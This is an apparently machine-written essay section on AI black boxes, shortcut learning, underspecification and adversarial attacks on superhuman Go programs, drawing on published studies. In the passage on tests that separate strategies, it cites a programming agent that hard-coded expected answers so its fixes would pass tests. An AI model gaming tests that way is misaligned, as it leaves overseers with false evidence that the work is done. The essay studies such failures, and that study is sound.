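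In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people are no more transparent than machines, but he argues that human minds are opaque in a stable and familiar way. They evolved slowly in similar environments and are much alike, whereas AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data for very different purposes. Hill's main example is the fear that an AI system might destroy humanity while pursuing some odd goal, but his point also applies to much more ordinary cases. An exam for radiologists doesn't need to check whether candidates would notice an upside-down scan, because anyone able to pass would notice. Examiners can't assume this about a neural network, so the same score is weaker evidence of its general competence.

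Hill concedes that the difference might disappear if people had observed one slowly changing kind of AI for a long time and found it as predictable as a person. His objection is therefore partly that people lack experience with these systems, which further testing could help remedy. But that experience would build up only if developers replaced their systems less often.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a double standard, arguing that people can redesign software but not brains, and so bear more responsibility for how software works. They cite the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. Its flight-control software relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the aircraft's nose down. Saying that the software "believed" the aircraft was climbing would explain little, because engineers had to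 know about the reliance on a single sensor to prevent another crash. They could find this explanation in the software's design because people wrote it, whereas nobody writes the corresponding part of a neural network. Testers could also have found the fault without examining the design, by simulating a broken sensor.

A human expert can also face questions, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. *What we owe to decision-subjects* argues that decision-makers owe consideration to the people whose loans or parole they decide, and that using an opaque system can breach this duty. Yet Durán and Jongsma (2021) point out in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners they could not fully explain. A hospital or bank can take responsibility for a network in the same way. That may be enough for a patient who wants compensation, but someone who wants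 to challenge a refused loan also needs to know which facts counted against them.

### Reliability as a reason to believe

Most people know almost nothing about how their eyes work, but they are justified in believing that there is a table in front of them because eyesight is usually right. Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Durán and Jongsma apply it to medical AI under the name computational reliabilism. They argue that if a program for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable, doctors are justified in believing its results even though nobody can follow its calculations.

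They list four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** researchers check whether a result reflects something central to the model or only an artificial feature of how they built it.
- **Track record:** earlier successes and failures show how well similar methods work.
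- **Expert judgement:** specialists assess the program and its results.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in a black box. Explaining a black box usually takes a second program, which might highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the answer. If the second program is opaque too, users have no more reason to believe the explanation than the original answer. This is a fair warning about explanations that nobody has checked, but it fits poorly with the rest of their view. If a good record can justify trust in the first program, it can justify trust in the second. Researchers can build such a record by changing the highlighted parts of an image and checking whether the answer changes as expected. Durán and Jongsma later count transparency as evidence of reliability, and Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) note in *We might be afraid of black-box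 algorithms* that they even call it necessary.

Véliz and colleagues add that a system can be reliable in one time and place but not another. They imagine a network that judges how severe a patient's cancer is. A toxic factory has raised the risk in one district, so in doubtful cases the network rightly favours a serious diagnosis for people with that postcode. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the network still favours that diagnosis, and some patients have unnecessary surgery. The mistake is hard to spot because patients who never needed the operation look like patients it cured. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials would reveal it, so their remedy is more behavioural evidence. But anyone who knew that the network used the postcode could have predicted the problem when the factory closed.

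Durán and Jongsma do not think that a justified belief settles what a doctor should do. Suppose a reliable network predicts that a premature baby is at high risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both could say they were putting safety first, and a more accurate or more transparent network would not determine how to weigh the danger of infection against that of the drugs.

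In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that interpretability has no precise meaning when people apply the term to algorithms, and that they mostly want it as a means to other ends, such as avoiding discrimination. They can often pursue those ends directly. For instance, an auditor who suspects discrimination can compare a system's decisions about different groups of people or examine its training data.

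Shen makes the boldest claim, that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while being able to run a system at will is both. On Shen's definition, trusting a system means expecting it to succeed at a specified task on a specified range of inputs. The degree of trust is a probability:

P(success at the task | evidence about the system's behaviour)

The evidence for accepting a black box can include tests under unusual conditions and mathematical proofs about the type of model. An explanation matters only if it helps predict the system's behaviour. Shen gives the example of heart patients with a new pacemaker, who check their pulse by hand at first and gradually come to trust the device without learning how it works.

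Shen's conclusion follows quite easily from this definition, because if trust concerns only what a system does, then seeing enough of its behavior must be sufficient. But a tester who can choose any input can still try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million uses. Shen grants that interpretability can require much less data than testing, and that it helps when people cannot fully specify what they want from a system. Testing is weakest in these two respects. Shen's argument therefore works better against the claim that trust always requires interpretability than against the claim that interpretability is often valuable.

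### Answers that people can check

Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given the answer 83 and 97 can check it by multiplying them. The check is the same whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a neural network or a lucky guess.

Mathematicians can now check long proofs in much the same way. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Its small core, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The researcher Sophie Huiberts reported that month in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the proof had passed Lean's check.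 On the day it released the disproof, OpenAI also proved how many steps it takes to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, in a standard model of computation. Andreas Maier describes the machine-checked Lean proof of that result in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026).

People can accept these results without understanding OpenAI's model. They do have to trust Lean's kernel, which people wrote and can read, and check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, since Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. This is the strongest case for accepting a black box because it does not depend on the system's past record. Even a model that was usually wrong, or was trying to mislead people, could produce a proof that they should accept.

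Few of the tasks people want AI to do come with such a check. Programmers can run new code on test cases, but these cover only some of the inputs, and the code may also do something nobody thought to test for, such as leaking data. They can sometimes prove that the code meets a precise specification, but this is a full check only if the specification states everything they care about. A security flaw is easy to demonstrate once someone has found it, but it is much harder to check that a program has none. A biopsy can confirm a tumour that a network has detected, but doctors don't perform biopsies on every patient it has cleared. The only way to be sure that a summary of a thousand-page report omits nothing important is to read the report. The results of advice on a career or an economic policy may take years to appear, and even then nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

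### Rudin's case for transparent models

A hospital or court has much less reason to accept a black box if a model that people can follow predicts just as well. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models...* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such models exist for many high-stakes decisions. She wants developers to build transparent models instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones. She argues that any simpler explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched it would make the black box unnecessary.

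Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. On data from Florida, she and her colleagues achieved similar accuracy with three rules. The rules predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. A defendant can check that the court has the right facts, and can object to the use of age or sex. Rudin expects such models to exist for many other problems because a data set often allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Developers therefore have a good reason to look for a simple model, though they may not find one.

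Others think that transparency usually reduces accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues quote the American defence research agency DARPA, which wrote in 2016 of an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. The size of the trade-off seems to depend on the kind of data. Theodoros Evgeniou, who studies business uses of AI, told The Edge Malaysia (2021) that black boxes were by far the most accurate models for medical images, but that early research found little difference on less complex data. An interview is weak evidence, but his view fits Rudin's examples. A short rule can use age and the number of earlier offences because each means something by itself, while a single pixel of a scan means almost nothing.

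Rudin's group has also built image networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of photographs from the training data. These were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. Users can see which parts the network compared, but the layers that judge how similar they are remain as hard to interpret as those in ordinary networks. Nobody has built a language model whose calculations a person can follow and that converses or writes software nearly as well as the opaque ones.

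Even where a transparent model exists, people disagree about how much it helps. In one set of American hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. A model that learned this pattern and helped decide who needed treatment might send asthmatic patients home. In 2015 the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues used a transparent model so that doctors could see and correct such patterns. It predicted about as well as the opaque models they compared it with, although London describes its use as a sacrifice of accuracy.

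London also argues that the model's prediction was correct, because asthmatic patients who receive the usual care really are less likely to die, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who should receive care. He thinks the remedy is to test each model on the exact decision it will support, and he warns that people may be tempted to treat a readable model's correlations as causes. But the records could not show what happens to asthmatic patients without intensive care, and using the pattern would have improved the model's score on a held-out test set from the same records. Someone had to notice the pattern before anyone could design a test to expose the danger, and a doctor could read it directly in a transparent model.

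## Systems with equal scores and different inner workings

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the test data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records is one example, and Lipton's imaginary network uses another when it labels everything orange a basketball. A test score cannot reveal a shortcut if the intended rule gives the same answers on the test.

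### Rules that agree on every test case

Imagine a hospital that trains a network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. It uses portable scanners for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. In this made-up data set, those happen to be the patients with pneumonia:

| Patients | Shadow on lung | Portable scanner | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in training set | yes | yes | yes |
| 40 in training set | no | no | no |
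| 10 in test set | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 in test set | no | no | no |
| Later patient, Ann | yes | no | yes |
| Later patient, Bob | no | yes | no |

A network that looks for shadows gets all 20 test patients right, and so does a network that recognises the portable scanner. The shadow network is also right about Ann and Bob, while the scanner network is wrong about both. Testing a million more patients from the same mix would not distinguish the two networks.

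Other rules fit as well. Two yes-or-no features can occur in four combinations, and the data settle the answer for only two of them. That leaves 2² = 4 possible rules: "shadow", "portable scanner", "both" and "either". In general, k such features have 2ᵏ combinations, and data that cover m of them leave this many rules with a perfect score:

2^(2ᵏ − m)

With ten features and data on 1,000 of the 1,024 combinations, about 17 million rules still fit the data. The training method makes some of them more likely than others, but the score does not show which one the network learned. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this underspecification, meaning that a training procedure could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data.

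The two rules give the same results as long as the mix of patients stays the same. Suppose half the hospital's patients have pneumonia, and the hospital starts using portable scanners for half of the patients without it. This changes a quarter of the test mix, so the total variation bound allows an error rate anywhere from 0 to 25 per cent. The shadow rule would still make no errors, while the scanner rule would be wrong for 25 per cent of patients.

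Even a model with two adjustable numbers can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues simulate an epidemic in which β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the case numbers can be used to estimate only this difference. A growth rate of 0.25 a day fits both β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.35 with D = 10. The model predicts that 15 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and 36 per cent with the second. Epidemiologists can resolve this by measuring how long patients stay infectious, which is evidence about part of the mechanism rather than about the forecasts. This works because D stands for something in the world, whereas a single weight in a neural network usually doesn't.

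### One hundred copies of a language model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested how much copies of the same model could differ. They took 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, and trained each one further to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies had the same pre-trained weights and the same training examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small final layer.

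On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. The copies also mostly agreed on individual questions. Of the 9,815 questions, all 100 copies answered the same 6,526 correctly and the same 526 wrongly.

The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model will predict that it does if it relies only on whether the first sentence contains all the words of the second. On sentences of this type, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with an average of 19 per cent. On another type, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" followed by "The doctors saw the manager", accuracy ranged from 4 to 76 per cent. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so even the best copies had not mastered the grammar and only relied on the shortcut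 less than the others did.

All the copies shared other faults. None scored above 4 per cent on passive sentences, where they had to recognise, for example, that "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers". Comparing the copies would not have exposed this fault, because they all gave the same wrong answers.

McCoy and colleagues point out that children hear very different sentences and still end up with much the same grammar. This supports Hill's argument that an exam score is better evidence about a person than about a machine. A person who judges 84 per cent of difficult sentence pairs correctly almost certainly knows who visited whom.

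Better training reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports results on the same trick sentences, averaged with easier ones on which the shortcut gives the right answer. A version of BERT with 42 million weights scored 52 per cent, and one with 340 million scored 78 per cent. The 110-million-weight version scored 54 per cent when trained with one program and 69 per cent when trained with another, although it scored about 84 per cent on the standard test both times.

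### The same effect in other fields

D'Amour and colleagues trained several copies of each of a range of systems, changing little more than the random numbers used in training. They compared the copies first on an ordinary held-out test and then on a stress test, which uses inputs chosen to check a particular kind of behaviour. These are some of their results:

| System | Copies | Ordinary test | Stress test |
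|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph classifier | 50 | 75.9% correct (standard deviation 0.1 points) | Pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct (standard deviation 2.4 points) |
| Larger photograph classifier | 30 | 86.2% correct (0.1 points) | Altered contrast: 46.2% correct (1.9 points) |
| Sentence similarity | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation of gender associations with women's share of each job: 0.3 to 0.7 |
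| Pronoun resolution | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Same correlation: 0.26 to 0.51 |

A higher score on the ordinary language tests barely predicted how much a copy relied on gender stereotypes. This is partly good news, because a model can be accurate without relying heavily on them. But a developer who chooses a copy only for its high test score leaves the degree of stereotyping largely to chance.

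The medical results were less dramatic. Ten copies of a network that diagnoses eye disease from photographs of the retina varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. Copies of a network that diagnoses skin conditions varied in accuracy on one skin type somewhat more than chance would suggest, but D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory.

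Sometimes all the copies do badly. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the 50 copies of the smaller classifier averaged only 26 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so choosing a different copy would hardly have helped.

D'Amour and colleagues therefore distinguish underspecification from cases in which a shortcut improves the test score. They cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected what doctors already knew, possibly including things not visible in the photograph, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse. In such cases, good training makes the fault more likely, and every copy will tend to have it. The asthma pattern is another example of a shortcut that improves the test score.

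### The pneumonia model

The neural network in the asthma story dates from the mid-1990s, when a large American project tested ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that those at low risk could be treated at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks predicted best. They measure performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5. On one data set, the neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature one weight, scored 0.77.

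The researchers also trained a system that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. They assumed the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They still decided not to use the network on patients, because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, if pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, the network might have recommended sending them home.

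Two decades later, Caruana and his colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of the patients with a transparent model. It calculates a risk score by adding up separate contributions:

score = b + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here b is a constant, each fᵢ depends on one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ depends on a pair of features. There are 46 features and ten pairs, so a doctor can see everything the model does in 56 graphs. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma graph showed the familiar fault, which a doctor could remove by setting asthma's contribution to zero.

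The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says the 1990s network had probably learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease too, but nobody knew because the rule-based system had no rules about them. The doubts about the network were therefore justified, although reading the rules had revealed only one of its faults.

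The researchers found the asthma problem by inspecting other models trained on similar data, and never inspected the neural network itself. They also needed medical knowledge to see that the pattern was dangerous. Like London, Caruana thinks the danger depends on how people use the model. In slides from 2022, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, he notes that the model would suit a health insurer. Testing on patients from another hospital might not have exposed the fault, since doctors there would probably also send asthmatic patients to intensive care.

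### The X-ray model that recognised hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the images from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana. A network they trained on both Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

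Much of the high score came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, would have given an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC was only 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 among NIH patients.

To check that the network was using this difference, Zech and colleagues varied it. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5 per cent. When both hospitals had the same rate, a network trained on the group scored 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, the score rose to 0.899 on held-out images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the improvement on held-out images clearly did not carry over to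 Indiana.

The researchers found this fault using outside data and explained it with the experiment on different pneumonia rates, both of which provided behavioural evidence. They also looked inside a separate network that they had trained to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for over 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influence the answer, showed that this network often used a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient, though most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital. This established that the information was available to the pneumonia network, but not that the pneumonia network used it.

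A network can also exploit differences within one hospital. Another of Zech and colleagues' networks correctly classified all 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai as coming from either a ward or the emergency department. The researchers inspected the images and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department stored its images with inverted colours.

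### The COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected a problem with how these groups had collected their data. Images of infected patients often came from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, so a network could get every answer right by recognising the source.

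They trained networks on data collected in this way, then tested them on held-out images and on images from other hospitals. According to their university department, the Allen School (2021), the networks still performed well on the held-out images, but their accuracy fell by half on those from other hospitals. Networks trained on data from a single region, which should have contained fewer such differences, also did much worse on images from elsewhere.

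The researchers tried to find out what the networks had learned only after outside data had shown that something was wrong. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they used heatmaps, altered the images with a second kind of network, and edited images by hand. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. Together, the heatmaps and altered images helped to show what was wrong.

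DeGrave and colleagues also warn that success on outside data does not prove that a network is using signs of disease. Zech and colleagues give the example of collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube. It might then do well at every hospital on X-rays of patients already under treatment, but miss new patients who need a diagnosis.

DeGrave thought doctors had rarely or never relied on such systems for diagnosis. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically usable models that a review found a year into the pandemic.

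### Current models

All these results are from before 2025, and the models were small by current standards. Much larger models may learn fewer of these shortcuts, as the larger versions of BERT did, but they could still learn some.

More recent evidence comes from AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as shopping on the web. In *Position*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) describe an experiment they ran with other researchers. They intercepted web pages on their way to an agent and changed one thing at a time, such as a product's price or rating. State-of-the-art agents responded far more strongly than human shoppers to every factor tested. In another of their experiments, agents used fragile rules of thumb, which did not always lower their final scores.

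So a current system's score still may not show how it makes decisions. However, these experiments compare agents with people, so they do not show how much two copies of one current model would differ. That difference matters in practice because companies often replace their models. If training is as underspecified as it was for BERT, an updated model could get the same benchmark scores while relying on different shortcuts.

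### Tests that separate strategies

Cherep and colleagues think the remedy is better behavioural testing. They give the example of two programming agents whose bug fixes pass all the same tests. One agent found the underlying error, while the other hard-coded the expected answers for the failing cases. A tester could tell them apart by reading the code changes or running the code on new cases.

They put the idea formally. Let M(A) be agent A's score and φ(A) some property that matters, such as its strategy. The score fails to identify the property if two agents can have

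M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B)

A good behavioural test T gives different results whenever the property differs:

φ(A) ≠ φ(B) ⇒ T(A) ≠ T(B)

In the made-up hospital, one X-ray of a patient like Ann is enough to distinguish the shadow rule from the scanner rule. McCoy's swapped sentences and Zech's groups with different rates of pneumonia work the same way. None of these tests required examining the model's internals, and this is strong evidence for the behavioural reply.

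D'Amour and colleagues describe three common test designs. A tester can compare results for different groups within the test set, such as patients with different skin types, or change the whole test set, for example by using images from a new camera. In the most precise design, the tester changes one detail of a single input, such as replacing "man" with "woman", and checks whether the answer changes when it shouldn't.

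Even then, the result can depend on the starting case. Suppose the hospital's network has learned the "either" rule and diagnoses pneumonia if the image shows a shadow or came from a portable scanner. Switching the scanner for a patient with a shadow doesn't change the diagnosis, so the network appears not to use the scanner type. The tester can find the fault only by switching the scanner for a patient without a shadow.

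### Knowing which factor to vary

An X-ray image has thousands of pixels and depends on the machines, settings and staff that produced it, and nobody can vary all of these. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that people often discover shortcuts "manually by chance or intuition".

McCoy and colleagues used their knowledge of grammar to guess which shortcuts a model might take. DeGrave and colleagues suspected the COVID-19 detectors before testing them because they knew how the data had been collected. Researchers can also search the data directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one irrelevant property of an X-ray, such as its sharpness. If such a classifier can separate infected from uninfected patients, the data set contains a shortcut. One popular COVID-19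 collection had shortcuts in both sharpness and contrast, while three collections curated by medical professionals had neither. Researchers still had to choose which properties to test.

Some behavioural tests can detect a shortcut without the tester having to guess what it is. Lee and colleagues describe earlier research on the task BERT performed, judging whether one sentence implies another. Models could often give the right answer when they saw only one of the two sentences. This showed that they were using a shortcut, but not which one. A tester could similarly black out the lungs on an X-ray and see whether the network still finds pneumonia.

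A developer could also look for suspicious inputs by collecting those on which copies disagree most and asking people to examine them. Pairs of D'Amour's smaller photograph classifiers gave different answers to 16 per cent of the ordinary test images, and to 51 per cent of the photographs of objects in unusual settings. This method would miss any shortcut that all the copies share, like the asthma pattern.

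Examining the model could in principle reveal a shortcut that nobody has thought of, and Lee and colleagues hope it will replace some of this trial and error. But they show that internal evidence can be ambiguous for the same reason as a test score. They imagine a model that translates English into Spanish, where "the doctor" must become masculine or feminine. In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a unit that makes the translation masculine, but they cannot tell whether it responds to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be correct. They can find out only by testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor or a man who is not a doctor. A later section covers experiments on whether researchers can predict from a model's internals which rule it has learned.

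## How far competence carries beyond the domain where it was shown

A machine's demonstrated domain is the range of tasks and conditions in which somebody has measured its performance. A good score there is a much weaker guide to what the machine can do outside that domain. With people, guesses about untested abilities tend to be right. For example, an employer who hires a graduate with top marks in mathematics usually expects the graduate to write a sensible email too, although no mathematics exam tests that.

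### Why exam scores reveal more about people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists study this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that would explain the pattern of scores. In the simplest version everyone has one general ability, g, and a person's score on test i is

sᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

where λᵢ is how strongly the test depends on g, and eᵢ covers everything else. If g and the scores are in standard deviations and the eᵢ are unrelated, the correlation between tests i and j is λᵢλⱼ. Suppose λ is 0.8 for a physics exam and 0.7 for an essay exam. The correlation is then 0.56, so people one standard deviation above average in physics are on average 0.56 above it in essay writing.

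The ADeLe Team, researchers who develop tests for AI models, explain why nobody can assume that machines show the same pattern. Like the philosopher Scott Hill, they point out that human abilities are stable while AI models change quickly. Psychologists also spent decades assembling tests varied enough to reveal the human pattern. Factor analysis detects an ability only if members of the group differ in it. A study of adults would miss the ability to count to ten, because nearly all adults have it, and a study of one year's language models would miss any ability they all lack.

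Studies have disagreed about how many underlying abilities language models have. The ADeLe Team cite two studies from 2023, one that found three abilities and another that found one, and a 2025 study that found two. They attribute the disagreement to the changing set of models and the narrow choice of benchmarks.

Even a perfect correlation between two benchmarks would support only comparisons between models. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower on talking to patients than on a medical exam, the exam would rank the models correctly for talking to patients. But if doctors scored about the same on both, a model that matched a doctor on the exam would score about 40 points below that doctor on talking to patients.

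### Whether a test measures what its name says

A score can also mislead people about the ability the test is named after. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about what the test is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a benchmark for "multi-step mathematical reasoning". The model solves school word problems, and a program checks whether each answer exactly matches the correct one. Anyone who treats the score as a measure of mathematical reasoning assumes that these problems are a fair sample of it and that little else affects the answers.

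A test score may not show how well a model would do on other tasks. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a special format, so a model can lose marks for formatting.

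Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found weaknesses in almost all of them. About a fifth of the papers did not define what they were measuring. Nearly half of the definitions given were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53 per cent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These judgements are fairly rough, since experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately.

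### Performance and competence

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, which is what the speaker says. A tired person who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). A machine may fail because of the test conditions rather than a lack of ability, so he recommended putting people and machines under similar constraints before comparing them.

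Success can be superficial too. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe test designs that make scores too low or too high. If each question contains ten simple sums and earns credit only when all ten answers are right, a model that gets 95 per cent of single sums right would pass only about 60 per cent of the questions (0.95¹⁰). Multiple choice inflates scores instead. A model that knows half the answers and guesses among four options for the rest would score 62.5 per cent on average. The two scores are almost equal, although the first model has nearly mastered its subject and the second knows only half of it.

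Drawing on research on animals, Cherep and colleagues similarly warn that failing to detect an ability does not show that it is absent. Changing the test conditions helps to show whether it is. If a system still fails with much more time and after practice on similar cases, the fault is probably not superficial.

### Superhuman Go programs and a trick that amateurs can learn

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a freely available program, plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the program searches possible continuations before it moves.

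In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy and could query KataGo's network about any position, but had no access to the weights. The program first learned to trick KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early and losing under the scoring rules for computer Go. This win was arguably a technicality, and a simple restriction on when KataGo could pass stopped the attack completely.

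The researchers then trained a new attacker against the restricted program, and it found a much more serious weakness. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and it often detects the threat only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a setting that the researchers estimate is much stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo searched 10 million steps per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 36 of 50 games.

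The attacker plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it easily. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur and one of the researchers, learned its strategy from its game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90 per cent of games. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes the strategy as simple enough to teach. A post in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* mentions a 5-kyu player, a mid-level amateur, who also reported using it successfully.

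Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Such rings rarely arise in games between people, so ordinary play seldom tested how KataGo handles them. An opponent who chooses the positions can make the mix of inputs as unusual as they like, and the total variation bound then gives no useful limit on failures.

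The researchers found the weakness by testing KataGo's behaviour, and looked inside the network only afterwards. They found that changing a single stone to break the ring made a few groups of units in one layer respond very differently. This suggested where the problem lay, but did not explain why KataGo misjudged the position.

### Attempts to repair the Go programs

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer beat the newest network in a 50-game test, but attackers with further training could. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the exercise with later networks:

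| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

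Tseng and colleagues tried two more repairs. They first trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing power, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 steps. They also built a Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, and ring attacks worked against it too. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other strong programs with the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program never plays an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.

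The attackers won less often against the repaired networks when KataGo searched deeply, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might make new attacks require too much computation to be practical. But no defence that Tseng and colleagues tested withstood a newly trained attacker, and they expect that a robust Go program would need significant design changes.

KataGo's failure does not look superficial, because it persisted despite extra thinking time and practice. KataGo's superhuman record did not show that it understood, as a professional Go player would, that a ring of stones can be captured. This lesson applies most directly to systems that face opponents, such as chatbots whose safeguards people try to get round. Nobody designs X-rays to fool the neural network that reads them at a hospital, so the network's ordinary error rate is a better guide to how it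 will perform.

### The uneven abilities of current models

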